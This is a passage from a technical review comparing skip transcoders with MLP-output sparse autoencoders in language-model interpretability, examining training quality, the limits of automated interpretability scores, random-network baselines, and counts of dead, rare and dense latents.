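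Paulo and colleagues believe that the skip connection's matrix represents the linear part of the MLP, so the latents can represent the rest. This is plausible, and it would explain why skip transcoders both reconstruct better and score slightly higher. They propose comparing the skip connection with a purely linear approximation of the MLP, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from the matrix alone.

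Until then, the interpretability scores leave out a drawback of the lower loss, because they are averages over latents and the skip matrix has none. A dictionary could move hard-to-explain computation into the matrix and keep its loss low without lowering its detection or fuzzing scores. Giving an SAE the same linear path wouldn't make the comparison fair, because an SAE's input and target are the same vector. The path would learn to copy the input, leaving the latents nothing to reconstruct.

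### Were the SAEs poorly trained?

The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B may have been badly trained, in which case low scores for them would reveal little about SAEs in general. In the layers that Paulo and colleagues report, these SAEs explain only 16.5% to 21.6% of the variance in the MLP's output, while the skip transcoders explain 67% to 82%. The percentages are directly comparable because both have the same target, and the SAE's task should be easier because it receives the MLP's output as input.

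The skip connection could account for part of this difference, because an SAE with $k = 32$ reconstructs activations from only 32 active latents. Still, the SAE's failure to explain about four fifths of the variance suggests that something went wrong in training.

An experiment on an image generator supports that suspicion. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained plain transcoders and MLP-output SAEs on FLUX.1[schnell], which processes image and text in separate streams. For each stream in each of three layers, they trained three dictionaries of each kind, with identical architectures and training settings but different objectives. At a given sparsity, the transcoders reconstructed about as well as the SAEs or modestly better, which is nothing like the Gemma gap. An image generator may behave differently from a language model, and the paper doesn't report interpretability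 scores for the SAEs, so the result bears only on how well an SAE can reconstruct when it is trained in the same way as a transcoder.

*Gemma Scope* offers a closer comparison because it includes MLP-output SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. Lieberum and colleagues trained the versions with 65,536 latents on 8 billion tokens, as many as Paulo and colleagues used, but updated the weights every 4,096 tokens. Paulo and colleagues used batches of 64 sequences of 2,049 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens per update. Each *Gemma Scope* SAE therefore received roughly 2 million updates, compared with about 61,000 for each SAE trained by Paulo and colleagues. Fewer, larger updates can work just as well with a suitable learning rate, and the skip transcoders received no more updates than the SAEs did. But a skip transcoder's linear path may need fewer updates to become useful than a dictionary of 131,072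 latents.

Without rescaling, differences in activation size could also make settings that work on Pythia fail on Gemma's MLP outputs. Activations differ by orders of magnitude between parts of the model, so Lieberum and colleagues rescaled them to a standard size before training.

An SAE can be a poor dictionary and still raise the model's loss only slightly. On Gemma, these SAEs' reconstructions miss about 80% of the variance but raise the loss by only 1.60%. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because one MLP's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it changes little of the input to later layers.

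Poor SAE training does not explain the whole pattern of scores, however. If it were the main reason for the transcoders' lead, the lead should be largest where the SAEs reconstruct worst. But the fuzzing gap is 11.8 or 15.1 points on Pythia-160M, where SAEs and skip transcoders explain similar shares of the variance, and 4.1 points on Gemma, where the SAEs explain much less.

This comparison across models is suggestive at best, because the models differ in many other ways. It also isn't certain that undertraining lowers an SAE's score. An SAE with random weights scores close to chance, but one that has learned only the most prominent patterns in its target might have latents that are unusually easy to describe. The Gemma SAE has the highest fuzzing and detection scores of any SAE in the table, and a better-trained one could score higher or lower.

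The objection therefore weakens the Gemma row most, since neither the gap in scores nor the gap in loss is a fair guide to how a good SAE would perform. It weakens the Pythia-160M result less, though the similar variance explained shows only that the SAE hadn't obviously failed, not that both dictionaries had equally suitable settings. Running the scoring pipeline on the *Gemma Scope* SAEs would be a more direct test, and the release also includes a set of plain transcoders for the same model that could be compared with them.

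### Unstated layers and later work

Paulo and colleagues report variance explained and loss increase for each of layers 10 to 22 of Gemma 2 2B, 0 to 10 of Pythia-160M and 0 to 14 of Llama 3.2 1B. They do not say which of these layers the 500 scored latents came from. EleutherAI has released the Llama skip transcoder without a model card, which would normally include such details.

The missing layer information matters because latents change with depth, as the many single-token latents in the first layer of GPT2-small showed. If the scores come from one layer per model, the transcoder's advantage might not extend to other layers. If they are averages over several layers, they could hide some where the SAE does as well or better. This also weakens the argument from Pythia-160M in the last section, which pairs variance figures for known layers with scores for unknown ones.

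In the 2025 follow-up, Quirke and colleagues specify that they scored 100 latents from each of four layers and trained three copies of each dictionary from different random starting points. But their main interpretability results compare ordinary skip transcoders with binary ones, whose latents can only be on or off, so they don't repeat the comparison with SAEs.

The way scores are averaged can change the result of a comparison. When every latent counted equally, binary skip transcoders matched or beat ordinary ones on fuzzing. When latents were weighted by how often they fire, the binary ones were often worse, because some of their latents fired on a very large share of tokens and had no clear meaning. Paulo and colleagues counted every latent equally in their comparison of transcoders with SAEs. Weighting by firing frequency could reverse their result too, but this is less likely because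 they found no significant difference in how often SAE and skip-transcoder latents fire.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides some independent support for transcoders, using a model built so that its true units are known in advance. It reports 3.8 times less error for a transcoder than for an MLP-output SAE, and the transcoder's latents match the true units more closely. This result supports the general preference for transcoders, but it doesn't replicate the interpretability scores because it measures recovery of known units. In the other SAEBench tests that Paulo and colleagues ran, sparse probing and feature absorption, transcoders had little or no advantage over SAEs.

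Paulo and colleagues recommend that researchers switch from MLP-output SAEs to skip transcoders. They also suggest that anyone planning to train several dictionaries on a model consider transcoders instead of the residual-stream SAEs that many researchers use. They didn't test this second suggestion, since they scored no residual-stream SAEs, but based it on earlier work. That work showed that SAEs at neighbouring points of the residual stream learn very similar latents, so training one for every layer wastes computing power, while SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different latents.

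## What automated scores do and do not measure

The skip transcoders that Paulo and colleagues trained beat MLP-output SAEs by 4 to 15 points on fuzzing. This is evidence that the transcoder latents are easier to understand only if latents with higher scores are easier to understand. Researchers have checked that assumption, mostly on SAEs, by judging latents without written descriptions and by scoring latents from networks with random weights.

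### Finding the odd one out

A detection or fuzzing score depends on both the latent and its description. A clear latent can score badly because the explainer model described it badly, and a reader may recognise some patterns without being able to put them into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore tested latents without using descriptions. Their test, intruder detection, adapts an older one for topic models, in which people pick out the word that doesn't belong in a list.

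Each question consists of five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent, all at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The judge has to identify the intruder. The active tokens are highlighted in the four passages, and a similar number of random tokens are highlighted in the intruder so that it doesn't stand out. For a latent that fires on reports of criminal charges, the highlighted words might be "charged" or "accused" in the four passages and "kettle" in the intruder. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. A latent's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over ten levels of activation strength.

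Paulo and Belrose answered the questions themselves for 56 latents from SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2-135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the activations were strongest. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the humans ranked the latents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85. In a smaller test on 40 latents, two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. The humans usually scored higher than Claude, which suggests that Claude wasn't relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

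The explanation-based scores agree less well with the human judges than Claude's intruder scores do. Across the 56 latents, human accuracy at finding intruders correlates at 0.84 with Claude's intruder scores, 0.69 with fuzzing, and 0.50 with detection. Fuzzing therefore accounts for about half of the variation in human accuracy, and detection for about a quarter. The sample is small, and a 95% interval for the detection correlation runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.67. The human scores are also noisy, since most are based on 10 to 20 questions per latent. But noise can't be the main reason for the weaker agreement, because Claude's scores were compared with the same human scores.

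A loose measure can still be good enough to compare averages over 500 latents, as long as its errors don't favour one kind of dictionary. Paulo and Belrose's results don't show whether this condition holds, because all four of their dictionaries were MLP-output SAEs. If SAE latents are harder for explainer models to describe than transcoder latents, the transcoder's lead should shrink in an intruder test. The open-source pipeline that produced the original scores includes this test, so running it on both kinds of dictionary should be fairly easy.

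The same method could check the claim that transcoder latents keep one meaning across their whole range of activation. In a second version of the test, all five passages activate the latent, but one activates it at a different strength. If a latent had a single meaning that was either present or absent, a judge could only guess, and would be right about 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weakly activating passage from among strongly activating ones 51% of the time, so many of these SAE latents seem to change meaning as they weaken. A lower figure for transcoders would support the claim more directly than the description-based evidence does.

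### Easy negatives

Quirke and colleagues found a latent in one of their binary skip transcoders whose scores were misleading. Its description was roughly "the verb 'search' and its variants", and it scored perfectly on detection and fuzzing. But when the researchers read the passages, they found several uses of "search" and related words on which the latent did not activate.

The scorer missed this because the pipeline randomly chose the passages where the latent was inactive, and a random passage rarely mentions searching. A harder test would include passages that fit the description but don't activate the latent.

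Balanced test sets make descriptions look like better guides to where a latent fires than they are in practice. Suppose a latent fires in one passage out of 1,000, and a scorer using its description accepts 90% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. With 50 passages of each kind, the scorer's accuracy is 92.5%. In 1,000 ordinary passages, however, it would wrongly accept about 50, while the latent fires in only one.

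Quirke and colleagues use the F1 score instead of accuracy because latents are silent far more often than they are active. F1 combines the share of accepted passages that activate the latent with the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts. But they calculate it on balanced sets, so it doesn't reflect how rarely latents are active. In the example above, F1 would be 0.92.

Random negatives raise scores for both SAEs and transcoders, but perhaps not equally. The description "the word 'search'" is right for a latent that fires on every "search" but wrong for one that fires only on some, and random negatives rarely reveal the error because they rarely contain the word. Transcoder latents seemed to depend more on context than SAE latents in the blind comparison with an MLP-input SAE. If they do, random negatives could inflate their scores more.

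### Weighting latents by how often they fire

Instead of counting every latent equally, as Paulo and colleagues did, one can weight each latent's score $s_i$ by the share of tokens $p_i$ on which it fires:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

In a hypothetical dictionary of 1,000 latents, 990 fire on 0.1% of tokens each and score 0.9, while the other ten fire on 30% of tokens each and score 0.5. The plain average is 0.90. But a typical token activates about four latents, three of them from the low-scoring ten, so the average weighted by firing frequency is only 0.60. Someone who picks latents at random will mostly find clear ones, even though the latents active on a particular word are mostly unclear. The weighted average is more relevant to circuit analysis, which starts from the latents active on a given prompt.

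The binary transcoders of Quirke and colleagues, which often lost their lead under weighting, resemble this example. On layer 9 of SmolLM2-135M, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no latent in the ordinary skip transcoder fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that because binary latents can't vary in strength, the information that weak activations usually carry ends up in these frequent latents.

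Binary transcoders sometimes stay ahead after weighting. In a single training run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, weighting narrowed the binary transcoder's lead on detection, from 0.84 against 0.67 to 0.70 against 0.67, but widened its lead on fuzzing, from 0.88 against 0.78 to 0.80 against 0.66.

A reversal is still possible there even though SAEs and skip transcoders have similar firing frequencies, because two dictionaries with identical frequencies can differ in how well their most frequent latents score. Reporting both averages would show whether a reversal occurs.

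High-scoring latents also don't generally affect the model's loss more than low-scoring ones. Quirke and colleagues sorted the latents of a binary transcoder by fuzzing score into groups that fired about equally often, then switched off one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had the same effect on the loss, except for two with very high scores, which had a larger effect.

### Scores for random networks

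A score that measures what a dictionary has discovered in a model should fall when there is nothing to discover. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. As a control, they also used the trained models but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

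For each SAE, 100 latents were scored on fuzzing, where chance is 0.5. On Pythia-6.9B, SAEs from the random models scored about as well as SAEs from the trained one, while the control stayed near chance. For small models such as Pythia-70M, SAEs from the random versions scored noticeably lower than SAEs from the trained ones.

A transformer with random weights hasn't learned anything about language, but its input is still language. Each word has a consistent embedding, most words are rare, and random layers may preserve much of this structure. An SAE can then learn a latent that fires on only one word, and such a latent is very easy to describe.

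To test whether the latents differed in kind, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it tended to be lower and didn't grow in this way. The fuzzing scores didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing extra.

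In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained transformer but randomised part of the SAE. One version kept each decoder vector close to its random starting direction throughout training (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). On the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, this SAE averaged 0.88 on a detection-style test of 200 latents, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

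This result is less damaging to interpretability scores than it looks, because the scores depend only on the encoder, and this SAE's encoder was trained without restriction. In a more relevant version, the encoder was frozen at random values and only the firing thresholds and the decoder were trained. About 30% of that SAE's latents scored above 0.7. The normal SAE averaged 0.90, which means at least about two thirds of its latents scored above 0.7. Randomizing the encoder therefore does lower the scores, though 30% is surprisingly high for a random encoder.

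### What this implies for a gap of 4 to 15 points

These baselines mainly undermine absolute claims, such as the claim that a fuzzing score of 86% proves a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. A difference between two dictionaries' scores is less affected, because Paulo and colleagues trained both dictionaries on the same model and text, so structure in the text can raise both scores. The scores are most informative about the trained encoders, which differ between the dictionaries.

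Transcoder latents may still score higher because they are simpler, rather than clearer. Heap and colleagues showed that latents tied to one or a few words can score as well as more abstract ones, so a dictionary could score higher by having more of these simple latents. The single-token counts in the blind human test are evidence against this explanation, but they involve a different kind of SAE. Measuring how latent activations are spread over tokens in both dictionaries would be a better check.

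In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) looked for transcoder latents that fire reliably on particular tokens, using the transcoder's weights to propose tokens and then running the model to confirm them. They found such tokens for 59% of latents in GPT2-small, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the latents they could describe well were of this kind. For the rest, descriptions based on activating text also did poorly. A transcoder's average score may therefore come largely from its simplest latents, although the same could be true of an SAE's.

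Part of the gap could also come from which vector each dictionary reads, since either the MLP's input or its output might give easily described latents even in an untrained model. Training both dictionaries on a copy of Pythia with random weights would show how much of the lead remains without any learned computation. Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines could be applied to transcoders, but they haven't done so and don't claim that their numbers would carry over.

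### When a latent fires and what it writes

None of these checks tests the decoder, and that omission matters more for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE reconstructs its input, so a latent tends to write back something like the pattern that made it fire. Quirke and colleagues even initialize their SAE's decoder as a copy of its encoder. Their transcoder's decoder starts at zero and learns to produce the MLP's output, which may have little in common with the input that made the latent fire.

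Golimblevskaia and colleagues give an example from layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B. Transcoder latent 91 fires on certain verbs and the word "on", and its main effect is to make the model continue with phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on". A description like "the word 'on' and some verbs in scientific writing" might score well on detection and fuzzing, but it would omit this effect.

The role of an SAE latent or neuron can also be unclear from its inputs alone or its outputs alone. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a unit that fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Only the two facts together suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

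Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether descriptions of a latent match its effect on the model's output. They amplified the latent while the model wrote text, and did the same for two random latents. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the judge picked correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating passages, and 56.5% of the time with descriptions based on the words that the latent's vector promotes. The descriptions based on promoted words were worse at predicting which inputs activate the latent. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best on both tests. The experiments covered SAEs and neurons but no transcoders.

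People who use transcoders for circuit analysis often examine by hand both what activates a latent and how the latent affects the output. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for a task where GPT2-small must complete a span of years with a later year. For each two-digit year, they calculated how strongly the token would activate a latent and how much the latent would raise the probability of that token coming next. They also traced a drop in the model's performance on the task to a single latent, which they could not have done from its activating passages alone. Hanna and Ameisen label latents from the inputs that activate them most strongly, then often set a latent to zero to check whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the label.

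Golimblevskaia and colleagues automatically scored about 250 transcoder latents per layer using the four measures of *FADE* (2025), an evaluation framework designed because a single score can mislead. Three of the measures concern when a latent fires. The fourth, faithfulness, tests whether changing the latent's activation moves the model's output in the direction the latent's description implies.

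Faithfulness was low for every method tested, including those that added the words a latent promotes to its description, though it rose in later layers. The transcoders tested include the Llama 3.2 1B skip transcoder that Paulo and colleagues released. So a description of a transcoder latent can accurately predict when the latent fires and still be of little use for predicting what happens when someone changes it.

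The descriptions may still be correct. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that a single transcoder latent's effect is too small to measure, because the latent contributes to only one MLP's output and the model has other ways to produce the same result. An SAE on the residual stream covers everything the model carries forward at that point, so its latents are easier to steer with. The researchers suggest testing groups of latents or whole circuits instead.

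*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that, for some prompts, switching off essentially all of the most active transcoder latents did not change the model's output. The researchers attribute this partly to the error term, the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce, which can still carry the relevant information when the latents are off.

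Effect-based tests need random baselines too. Korznikov and colleagues used a test that swaps latent activations between cities such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checks whether the country the model gives changes while other facts stay the same. The SAE with nearly random decoder directions scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the normal SAE.

A fair test of how latents affect the model's output would compare transcoders with MLP-output SAEs, because both write to the same place in the model. One could amplify latents from each until they changed the model's predictions by the same amount, then ask a judge to match descriptions to the resulting text. Paulo and colleagues left steering to future work. They could not adapt the existing benchmarks for unlearning and concept erasure, which assume that the latents contain all the information at a position in the residual stream.

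## Dead, rare and dense latents

The interpretability scores in earlier sections come only from latents that fire often enough to supply test passages. Many dictionaries also contain dead latents, which never fire, and rare latents, which fire too seldom to test. Dense latents fire on a large share of all tokens and are often hard to describe. If SAEs and transcoders contain different proportions of these kinds of latents, comparing their average scores can mislead.

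### Thresholds and sample sizes

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample of data used to check it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which proposed TopK for SAEs, counts a latent as dead if it doesn't activate over 10 million tokens. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies SAEs to a weather model and uses 5 million of that model's internal vectors instead of tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski use about 2 million tokens for one of their counts and about 200,000 for another.

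If a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the probability that it stays silent over $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

A latent that fires on average once per million tokens has an 82% chance of not firing in a sample of 200,000 tokens, which would make it look dead. The chance falls to 14% for 2 million tokens and about 0.005% for 10 million. These probabilities assume that firings are independent, but real firings come in clumps. A latent for a particular chess opening might fire 20 times in one article and then not for millions of tokens, so even a large sample misses more latents than independence would imply.

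There is no agreed threshold for calling a latent rare. A practical one is the number of examples that a scoring method needs, though whether a latent reaches it depends on the sample. A latent is usually called dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and a few thousand tokens from varied texts are enough to identify most dense latents.

### Firing rates in a TopK dictionary

TopK fixes the total amount of firing. With $k = 32$, 32 latents fire on each token, so the firing rates of all the latents add up to 32. Paulo and colleagues used 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, which gives a mean rate of

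$$\frac{32}{32{,}768} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}.$$

Over 10 million tokens, the average latent in such a dictionary fires about 9,800 times.

The more latents are dead, the more often the live ones fire. If half are dead, the live ones fire on 1 token in 512 on average, and if 90% are dead, on about 1 in 102. Each live latent then has to cover more kinds of text, which could make it harder to describe. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly argues that if 70% of a 32,000-latent dictionary is dead, it can represent at most 9,600 concepts, and the surviving latents may each have to combine several. Two dictionaries of the same nominal size may therefore differ greatly in effective size.

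Dense latents take up places that other latents could have had. If 40 latents each fire on 40% of tokens, together they fill an average of 16 of the 32 places on each token. The other 32,728 latents share the remaining 16, so their mean firing rate falls to about 1 in 2,046 tokens.

The fixed number of active latents per token also limits how many latents can be dense. Each dense latent is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so a dictionary with $k = 32$ has fewer than 320 of them, or under 1% if it has 32,768 latents. A random sample of 500 latents from that dictionary would include fewer than five dense ones on average, so they barely affect a score that weights every latent equally.

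### The density plots of Paulo and colleagues

In an appendix, Paulo and colleagues plot two quantities for SAE and transcoder latents. One is density, the share of tokens on which a latent fires. The other is the latent's mean activation over all tokens, which depends on both how often and how strongly it fires. Mean activation is harder to compare across dictionaries because its scale is arbitrary. Doubling every encoder vector and encoder bias while halving every decoder vector would double it without changing the dictionary's output.

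The paper's main text says these plots show no significant differences, which suggests that SAEs and skip transcoders are "similar on a mechanistic level". The caption, however, says that plain and skip transcoders have similar densities, with fewer high-density latents and more low-density ones. The comparison is presumably with SAEs, though the caption doesn't specify this.

Both statements could be true if the distributions largely overlap but differ somewhat at the ends. The caption is more specific, so it is the better guide to the direction of any difference. Neither statement shows how large any difference is, because the paper reports no statistical test and no count of latents above or below a given density. Even a very small shift could be statistically significant, since each dictionary has tens of thousands of latents.

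A TopK SAE and a TopK transcoder with the same $k$ and the same number of latents have the same mean density. If the transcoder has fewer dense latents and more rare or dead ones, latents of intermediate density must account for a larger share of its firing. This would probably raise the transcoder's average interpretability score relative to the SAE's when latents are weighted by firing frequency, provided that dense latents score poorly in both.

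Paulo and colleagues don't consider the extra low-density latents a problem, because when they wrote, methods existed for removing them but not for regularizing high-density ones. High-density latents can now be regularized too. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe training SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with a penalty on latents that fire very often.

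### Why latents die and how researchers revive them

A latent with zero activation adds nothing to the output, so its gradient is zero and it learns nothing. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* distinguishes two ways a latent can be dead from the start of training. Its pre-activation may be negative on every input, so that ReLU always sets it to zero, or its pre-activation may never be among the $k$ largest.

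Large offsets in the model's activations can cause dead latents. If every activation vector contains the same large component, latents whose encoder vectors point along that component fire, while those that point the other way stay silent. Identical SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Latents can revive if the dictionary's bias learns to cancel the offset, but where the offset was large, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million training steps.

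Dead rates also depend on which activations the dictionary reads. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that SAEs on the attention outputs of Llama 3.1 8B have a consistently higher share of dead latents than SAEs on its residual stream. The paper links this to the attention outputs varying along fewer effective directions. An MLP's input and output could differ in a similar way. Since a transcoder reads the input and an MLP-output SAE reads the output, they could have different dead rates for reasons unrelated to their training targets.

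Dead latents tend to be a bigger problem in larger dictionaries. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and cites an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Anthropic had used resampling, which reinitializes dead latents during training, typically by resetting their weights toward inputs that the dictionary reconstructs badly.

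Another common remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents with the highest pre-activations to predict the error left by the live latents, which gives them a gradient again. A third remedy initializes the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, so each latent's encoder and decoder vectors start out equal. With the auxiliary loss and this initialization together, only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents.

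In the weather model, even with these remedies, SAEs with fewer active latents took much longer to revive their dead ones, and some never revived them all. Newer methods try to prevent dead latents. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the weights during training and reports almost no dead latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports none in SAEs with 16 and 34 million latents when the method selects tokens for each latent rather than latents for each token.

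Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder helps an SAE because a latent that writes back the direction it detects immediately reduces the error. This method has no direct counterpart in a transcoder, because the MLP usually turns an input direction into a different output direction. Copying a transcoder's decoder vectors into its encoder is possible, since both have the same number of entries, but would give a poor initial guess.

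Paulo and colleagues instead initialize the skip transcoder's decoder at zero, so a latent adds nothing to the output until it has been among the top $k$ and training has begun to update its decoder weights. In the follow-up by Quirke and colleagues, SAEs start with matching encoders and decoders. If the original comparison did the same, its SAEs had some protection against dead latents that its skip transcoders lacked. Dunefsky and colleagues used neither resampling nor an architecture that prevents dead latents. Lieberum and colleagues give this as a reason why the results of Dunefsky and colleagues are hard to compare with other SAE research.

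Shabalin and Piotrowski found an initialization better suited to transcoders. In the gated MLPs of Gemma and Qwen models, each neuron has two input vectors, "gate" and "up", and a strongly active neuron responds mainly to their sum or their difference. They initialized each of a transcoder's encoder vectors to one of these directions, chosen at random, and added 10% noise so that duplicates could diverge. The decoder still started at zero.

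Transcoder latents can be initialized from the MLP's neurons instead of at random. One comparison of the two methods used layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, with several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels and three training runs for each setting. Starting from neurons left fewer latents dead over 2 million tokens, mainly when $k$ was below 64, and reached the same loss sooner. A plausible reason is that the MLP already reads from the neurons' input directions, so a latent that starts there can help predict the MLP's output. However, the trained latents also resemble neurons much more closely, which is a disadvantage when comparing them with SAE latents.

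Other training details can have even larger effects. Shabalin and Piotrowski used two codebases to train TopK transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, both with $k = 64$ and 262,144 latents. Over about 200,000 tokens, 259,000 latents fired at least once in one transcoder and only 83,000 in the other. They suspect that the scale of the initial encoder weights is partly responsible. Since two transcoders can differ this much, a difference in dead latents between an SAE and a transcoder is little evidence about the effect of their training targets unless their training setups otherwise match closely.

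### What dense latents do

Dense latents might be artefacts of training or might represent something that is active on many tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents of a layer 25 SAE from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still appeared. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the model's activations.

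Many dense latents form pairs in which the two encoder vectors are nearly opposite, and so are the two decoder vectors. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line.

Sun and colleagues identified roles for some dense latents. In early layers, some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. In middle layers, some pairs of latents seem to track which of a text's main topics is under discussion, and the topics differ from one text to the next. Other latents affect how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is. At layer 25, several promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One of these fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 next tokens it affects most begin with R.

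Descriptions based on activating passages could easily miss such roles, so a dense latent with a low interpretability score may still be meaningful. But Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparser ones.

No one appears to have repeated these tests on transcoders. Transcoders might need fewer dense latents than residual-stream SAEs, because they don't have to encode a signal such as position where it doesn't affect the MLP's output. A skip transcoder might need fewer still, because its linear path can carry a signal that is present on every token. But Paulo and colleagues, in the caption to their density plots, describe plain and skip transcoders as similar, which suggests that the linear path doesn't replace many dense latents.

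### Dead and dense rates in open releases

The best evidence would come from an SAE and a transcoder trained on the same layer with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) come close to this comparison in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They evaluated an SAE and a transcoder at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using an MLP-output SAE from *Gemma Scope* with about 16,000 latents.

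| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | MLP-output SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that fired at least once | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Variance explained | 69.9% | 63.7% |

The SAE has only about 200 dead latents, too few to matter much in a comparison of average scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, Ye and colleagues report that every latent fired in a layer 16 SAE with about 32,000 latents, but they give no figure for a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 99.2% of latents fired in a transcoder of the same size for that model, though at layer 21 and in a separate evaluation.

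Shabalin and Piotrowski also counted live latents in other released transcoders, two thirds of the way through each model. They found that 63% to 81% of latents were alive in the *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders and 85% to 99% in those for Qwen 3. Sparser transcoders tended to have fewer live latents. On Gemma 3 4B, 67% were alive in a transcoder with about 47 active latents per token, compared with 76% in one with about 154. There are no matching counts for SAEs.

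*Gemma Scope 2* could provide matched comparisons, since McDougall and colleagues trained MLP-output SAEs for every layer, along with transcoders with and without skip connections for the same layers. It is less useful for comparing dense latents. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the frequency penalty prevented high-frequency latents from forming, so their absence would reflect the penalty. Matched SAE and transcoder rates for dense latents do not seem to be available for the Gemma, Llama or Qwen releases.

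### Averages that leave out rare latents

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline gives 40 activating passages to the explainer model and 50 to the scorer. If the two sets don't overlap, a latent needs 90 activating passages in the sample of 10 million tokens, so it has to fire at least once per 110,000 tokens or so. Rarer latents can't receive a full score. Other evaluations have their own thresholds. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, lists a "dead latent threshold" of 15 in the scoring settings on its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. This is presumably the number of activations a latent needs to be included.

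Leaving dead latents out of an average interpretability score is reasonable, because there is nothing to describe. Leaving out rare ones can make a dictionary look better than it is. In a hypothetical comparison, dictionary A averages 80% on the 90% of its live latents that fire often enough to score, and dictionary B averages 84% on 60% of its live latents. If the unscored live latents in both would average 60%, the averages over all live latents are 78% for A and 74.4% for B, so A is 3.6 points ahead even though B's reported average is 4 points higher.

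If transcoders have more low-density latents, as the caption to the density plots indicates, this could have favoured them in the main comparison. Paulo and colleagues don't report how many latents they couldn't score. If every SAE latent could be scored, and every unscored transcoder latent would have performed at chance (50%), about 32% of the skip transcoder's live latents would have to be unscored to eliminate the fuzzing gap on Pythia-160M with $k = 32$. The figure is 24% on Llama and only 12% on Gemma.

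The Pythia result therefore looks fairly robust. The Gemma result is less so, because its gap is smaller and its dictionary is four times as wide. With 131,072 latents and $k = 32$, the mean firing rate is 1 in 4,096, so the same sample contains a quarter as many examples of the average latent. For Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 95.5% of latents fired at least once in an openly released skip transcoder with the same width and $k$ as the one in the main comparison. A very large number of dead latents is therefore unlikely for Llama, but it is still unclear how many latents fired too rarely to score.

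Rare latents may also score well above chance, because a latent that fires only on, for example, one uncommon surname is easy to describe. Whatever their scores, rare latents make little difference to circuit analysis. Even if 40% of the latents in a 32,768-latent dictionary fired less than once per 110,000 tokens, they would account for under 0.4% of all firings at $k = 32$, so leaving them out would hardly change an average weighted by firing frequency.

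## Sparse probing and feature absorption

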